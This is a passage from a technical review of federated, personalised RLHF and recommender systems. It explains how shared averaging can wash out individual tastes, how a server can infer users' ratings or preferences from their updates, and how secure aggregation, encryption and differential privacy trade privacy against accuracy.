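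But this is a weak test of whether recommendations are personal. A film someone watched is likely to be more popular than three films chosen at random, so a policy can do well by picking the most popular film. Wang and colleagues don't report how many different films each method recommends. The policy also picks from only four films, while a recommender has to choose from a whole catalogue.

The method also wouldn't remove the averages that caused problems for Li and colleagues. If Ana and Ben were in one cluster, it would subtract the same number from the scores of all three films, and the comedy would still get a positive advantage from both. That doesn't matter for the exact-match reward in the MovieLens experiment, but it would matter if a developer combined the method with collaborative-filtering scores.

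### When the policy is averaged too

Federated personalised RLHF adds another step at which individual tastes can be lost, because FedRLHF's server averages the clients' policies. In the three-film example, Ana's phone would raise the documentary and lower the thriller, Ben's would do the opposite, and both would raise the comedy. Averaging would preserve only the comedy's rise, even though each phone keeps its own reward.

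Fine-tuning after the last round might restore the differences. But the FedGD experiment suggests that this can take much longer when most clients push the shared model in the same direction, as they would for widely liked films. Nobody has tested this on FedRLHF.

Centring is also harder in a federated system. Ana's phone has only her scores, so it can't work out how much everybody else likes the comedy. The server would have to collect scores from a sample of users. The sample might not need to be large, because estimating the averages from 500 histories instead of 4,000 made almost no difference on Beauty (1,823 products ranked first, against 1,830). But Li and colleagues used one scorer for everybody. Separate reward models fitted to comparisons have no common zero and may have different scales, so the phones would first have to make their scores comparable.

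FedRLHF's MovieLens test can't show whether any of this happens, because it measured how well the system predicted ratings and ordered each user's films. Its ten clients, or even the 50 in the appendix, also provide too few lists to tell whether recommendations are converging on a small part of the catalogue.

The missing test would treat at least several hundred real viewers as clients and rank the whole catalogue for each in four ways: with the client's own reward model, its policy after local training, the averaged policy, and the averaged policy after a final round of fine-tuning. Researchers would count how many different films rank first at each stage and measure the hit rate, separately for viewers with popular and niche tastes. They could run the same comparison on pooled data to separate the effect of averaging from that of the reward. *FedeRank* (2020) counted how often each item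 appeared in users' top-ten lists in a federated recommender, so the measurement is feasible.

If variety and the hit rates for niche viewers fell between the first two stages, the reward would need correcting. If they fell only after averaging, and fine-tuning didn't restore them, clients would need to keep part of the policy private, as they do in FedPDPO.

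## Whether feedback kept on the device is private

Federated methods require extra work from users' devices so that feedback can stay on the phone, which is meant to keep it private. But the phone calculates its updates from that feedback, so whoever receives an update can try to infer the feedback from it.

### What an update reveals

In the example of federated collaborative filtering, Ana had watched a motor-racing documentary and her phone sent the correction (0.2, 0.8). Ben hadn't watched it and his phone sent (−0.4, −0.1). The server has the film's list, (0.5, 0.5), and can compute its dot product with each correction. The result is 0.5 for Ana and −0.25 for Ben, and the sign shows who watched the film. If s is the predicted value and c is the weight, the dot product is c(1 − s)s for a film the user watched and −cs² for one they didn't. When s is between 0 and 1, the first is positive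 and the second is negative, so the server can recover a user's viewing history from one round of updates.

Star ratings take slightly longer to expose. *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies a system in which the correction a user's device sends for each film is essentially (rating − prediction) × the list of numbers that represents the user. Unrated films get a correction of zero, so the non-zero corrections show which films the user rated. Chai and colleagues proved that two successive updates also expose the ratings themselves.

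Suppose Ana's list is (1, 2) and she has rated only one film, whose list is (1, 1). The system predicts 3 stars and she gave it 4, so her phone sends the correction 1 × (1, 2). This shows the server that Ana's second number is twice her first, but not how large they are, and a rating of either 4 or 5 stars would fit. Her phone then adds 0.1 × the error × the film's list to her own list, which makes it (1.1, 2.1). Her next correction is a multiple of this new list, which reveals that the ratio between her numbers has fallen from 2 to 1.91. A 5-star rating would have reduced it to 1.95 or 1.35, so the rating must be 4.

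The server can do this while running the training exactly as agreed, by examining what it receives.

### Reward models and adapters

Similar algebra applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows that one comparison changes the weights by a multiple of the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. Suppose Carla chooses between an answer that scores (3, 0) for detail and friendliness and one that scores (0, 3). Her update is a positive multiple of (3, −3) if she picks the first and of (−3, 3) if she picks the second, so a server that wrote both answers can tell which she picked. Adding up many comparisons makes individual choices harder to recover, but the total still reflects her tastes.

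Large networks are harder to analyse, and a LoRA adapter gives the server much less information than a full set of weights, but that can still be enough to recover users' data. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes how a malicious server could do this from LoRA updates by tampering with the model it sends out. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA alone does not prevent leakage from image models. One proposed defence, *AEGIS* (2026), freezes the parts of a language model that determine the attention between words. The two attacks concern LoRA training in general, not FedPDPO, but FedPDPO's clients also send the server a LoRA adapter in every round.

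A trained model can also reveal its training data. A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in that data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested this on comparisons of answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They measured how often the attack ranked a comparison from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.93 on a model trained with DPO, but only 0.52 on one trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. On film reviews, an easier task, the scores were 0.56 and 0.51 respectively.

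Ordinary RLHF trains the policy on a reward model's scores, not directly on users' comparisons, which helps protect the comparisons if users receive only the policy. The protection may be weaker in federated training, where the server may also receive the reward model, which is trained on the comparisons. Feng and colleagues attacked only the policies, so their results don't show how much a reward model reveals. FedDPO, FedPDPO and pFedDPO all use DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

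### Hiding the updates

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the clients' updates without revealing any individual update. In one common design, pairs of phones agree on random numbers that cancel out. If Ana adds (5, −3) to her correction and Ben subtracts it from his, the server receives (5.2, −2.2) and (−5.4, 2.9). The server can't work out either correction from these, but they still add up to the correct total of (−0.2, 0.7), so the model is as accurate as it would be without the random numbers.

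Chai and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This also preserves accuracy but takes a lot of computing. With 610 users and 2,560 films, one round took 96 minutes when phones sent an encrypted correction for every film. It took under six minutes when they sent corrections only for films their users had rated, but this again reveals to the server which films those were. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of films, so the dataset's full catalogue of 9,724 would take about six hours per round. The users also share one secret key, so any one of them could expose everyone's data by giving it to the server.

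Both techniques hide the updates but not the result. If only Ana and Ben take part, Ben can subtract his own correction from the total and recover Ana's. He couldn't do this among thousands of users, but the finished model may still reveal individual comparisons, as Feng and colleagues' DPO models did.

### Differential privacy for a record and for a user

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one entry, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes E,

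P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, changing Ana's entry cannot make any outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely. Developers usually achieve this by capping each entry's influence on training and adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate.

The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as an entry. If an entry is one comparison and ε is 0.5, the guarantee for a user who makes 20 comparisons weakens to ε = 10. Changing all her answers could then make an outcome 22,000 times as likely, so she has hardly any protection.

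Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, examine how to protect all of a user's answers together. One simple method flips some answers at random. For ε = 1, a user with one answer reports it truthfully 73% of the time, but a user with 20 answers can report each truthfully only 51% of the time. In their error bound for this method, quadrupling the number of answers per user doubles the error, so more feedback per user makes the learned reward less accurate.

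The proposed method averages the training signal from all of a user's answers, removes outliers and then adds noise. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the bound on its error. The method protects only the user's choices, because it treats the prompts and responses as public. That may suit paid labellers, but in a recommender the list of films someone has rated can itself be sensitive.

The amount of noise in the total also depends on who adds it. If users trust the server, it can add noise once to the total, but otherwise each phone has to add its own. When 10,000 phones each add as much noise as the server would have added, the total is 100 times as noisy. With secure aggregation, each phone can add a hundredth as much and rely on the other phones' noise to help hide its update.

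### Private reward learning

Cho and Sun protect the whole record, which consists of the prompt, both answers and the choice. They add noise only while training the reward model. The policy depends on the feedback only through that model, so deriving the policy causes no further privacy loss. The system can then score a shop's whole catalogue or, as with PReF, several candidate answers.

They bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

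shortfall ≤ η × d / n + η × d / (n² × ε²)

Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, and η is 1/β, so a larger η lets the policy move further from its starting point. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the extra error from protecting privacy. They also proved that, with enough data, no private method can do substantially better.

The second term is 1/(nε²) times the first. With ε = 0.1, this ratio is 0.0005 for 200,000 pooled comparisons, so privacy adds almost no error. For one person's 20 comparisons, the ratio is 5. The theorem requires more data than that, but the ratio still shows that noise with little effect on a shared reward would overwhelm a personal one. A personal reward that never leaves the phone doesn't need the noise.

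On 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the private reward model predicted 58.9% of held-out choices at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Private DPO predicted about 52%, but that figure isn't quite comparable because Cho and Sun judged DPO by the probabilities its policy gave the answers. Their main results include no reward model trained without noise, so they don't show how much the privacy protection reduced accuracy. The method learns one reward on one server, and Cho and Sun leave to future work both differing preferences and feedback spread across devices.

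### Releasing artificial comparisons

Developers who would rather pool feedback can also offer a formal guarantee. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, introduce DPPrefSyn, which turns real comparisons into artificial ones that a company could share:

1. A server holding the real comparisons sorts them into clusters, usually five, according to how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. It fits a reward to each cluster, adding noise throughout.
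2. A language model writes five answers to each prompt in a public dataset.
3. For each prompt, the server picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely. It records the answer with that cluster's highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected.

With ε = 2, a model trained on artificial comparisons beat the preferred answers in HH-RLHF 56.5% of the time, according to GPT-4o. The same model trained on the real comparisons, with no privacy protection, did so 38.7% of the time. But most of this gain came from the language model's better writing, since imitating the artificial "chosen" answers already gave 55.2%, before DPO used the comparisons. Gao and Yang report that DPPrefSyn still beat private training on real data when both used the same prompts or the same source of answers.

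They also ran Feng and colleagues' membership attack, which at ε = 4 scored about 0.51 on models trained on artificial data and 0.62 to 0.70 on models trained privately on real data. It also scored about 0.51 on models trained on artificial data made without noise, so the low score seems to come from keeping the real comparisons out of the final training, not from differential privacy.

DPPrefSyn's privacy guarantee covers a single comparison, not everything a user contributes. Users also have to trust the server that holds the real data, which federated learning is meant to make unnecessary. DPPrefSyn clusters comparisons rather than people, so its artificial data can preserve a variety of tastes without showing which ones a given user has. Training a personal model would therefore still require feedback from that user.

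### Grouping users and hiding them

Many personalised methods require the server to hold some information about each user's taste. FedGD's server has to record which group each client belongs to so that it can sample groups evenly. FedVPA-GP's server forwards a summary of each client's taste variable to other users' devices. In Koo and colleagues' plots, these variables form separate clusters for the helpfulness and harmlessness clients. Clearer separation means the method can personalise better, but it also reveals more about each client's taste.

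Secure aggregation would hide this information, but the server could then no longer sort the phones into clusters. Each phone could instead choose its own cluster by testing every cluster's model on its own data. It would then send a masked update for every cluster, with zeros for all but the one it chose. With four clusters, each phone would upload four times as much. The server also could not sample evenly across clusters, because it would not know which phones belong to which cluster.

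Under differential privacy, sampling large and small groups evenly also gives users with rare tastes a weaker guarantee, because they are in the small groups and take part more often. Each round a client joins adds to its total ε. When Kim and colleagues sampled evenly from groups of 15 and five clients, those in the small groups took part about two and a half times as often. If each round added 0.1 to a client's ε, simple addition over 200 rounds would give a total of about 4.5 in the small groups and 1.8 in the large ones. More careful accounting would lower both totals, but the total would still be higher in the small groups.

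Differential privacy for a whole user also limits how much any one user can change the shared model, so the model can't learn a taste that only one person has. The practical solution is to add noise to the shared part and keep the personal part on the device, as the designs of PFedRec, FedPDPO and pFedDPO would allow. The device must then run the personal part, because using it on a server to choose films would reveal the user's taste to the server.

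### What has a guarantee, and what would test it

FedRLHF, FedVPA-GP and FedGD have no formal privacy guarantee, and the training steps of FedPDPO, pFedDPO and APO include neither noise nor encryption. All six rely on keeping the raw feedback on the device for privacy. Some recommenders add further protection. Chai and colleagues' encrypted system provably hides the corrections from the server as long as no user hands over the key, but it doesn't limit what the finished item lists reveal. *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Masks* (2021) describes another version of federated matrix factorisation that adds noise for differential privacy, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

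A test of the privacy claim could treat the 1,500 PRISM participants as clients and give an attacker everything the server receives during training, including group labels and user variables. The attacker would guess which of two answers each person preferred. A second attacker would make the same guesses knowing only how other people had chosen. This baseline is needed because if 90% of people prefer one answer, guessing that answer is usually right even when nothing leaks. The difference in accuracy between the two attackers would measure how much the information sent to the server reveals. Researchers should report this difference for each user, since people with unusual tastes may be the most exposed.

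They would repeat the test with secure aggregation and with several levels of user-level differential privacy, measuring the accuracy of the personal models each time. If the leak disappeared while the personal models kept most of their accuracy advantage over a shared reward model, the result would support the main claim for federated personalisation. If stopping the leak took enough noise to erase that advantage, users would have to choose between privacy and personalisation. A failed attack would still be only weak evidence of privacy, because someone may find a better one. Lasting assurance would require a user-level privacy guarantee that covers everything the phone sends over all rounds.
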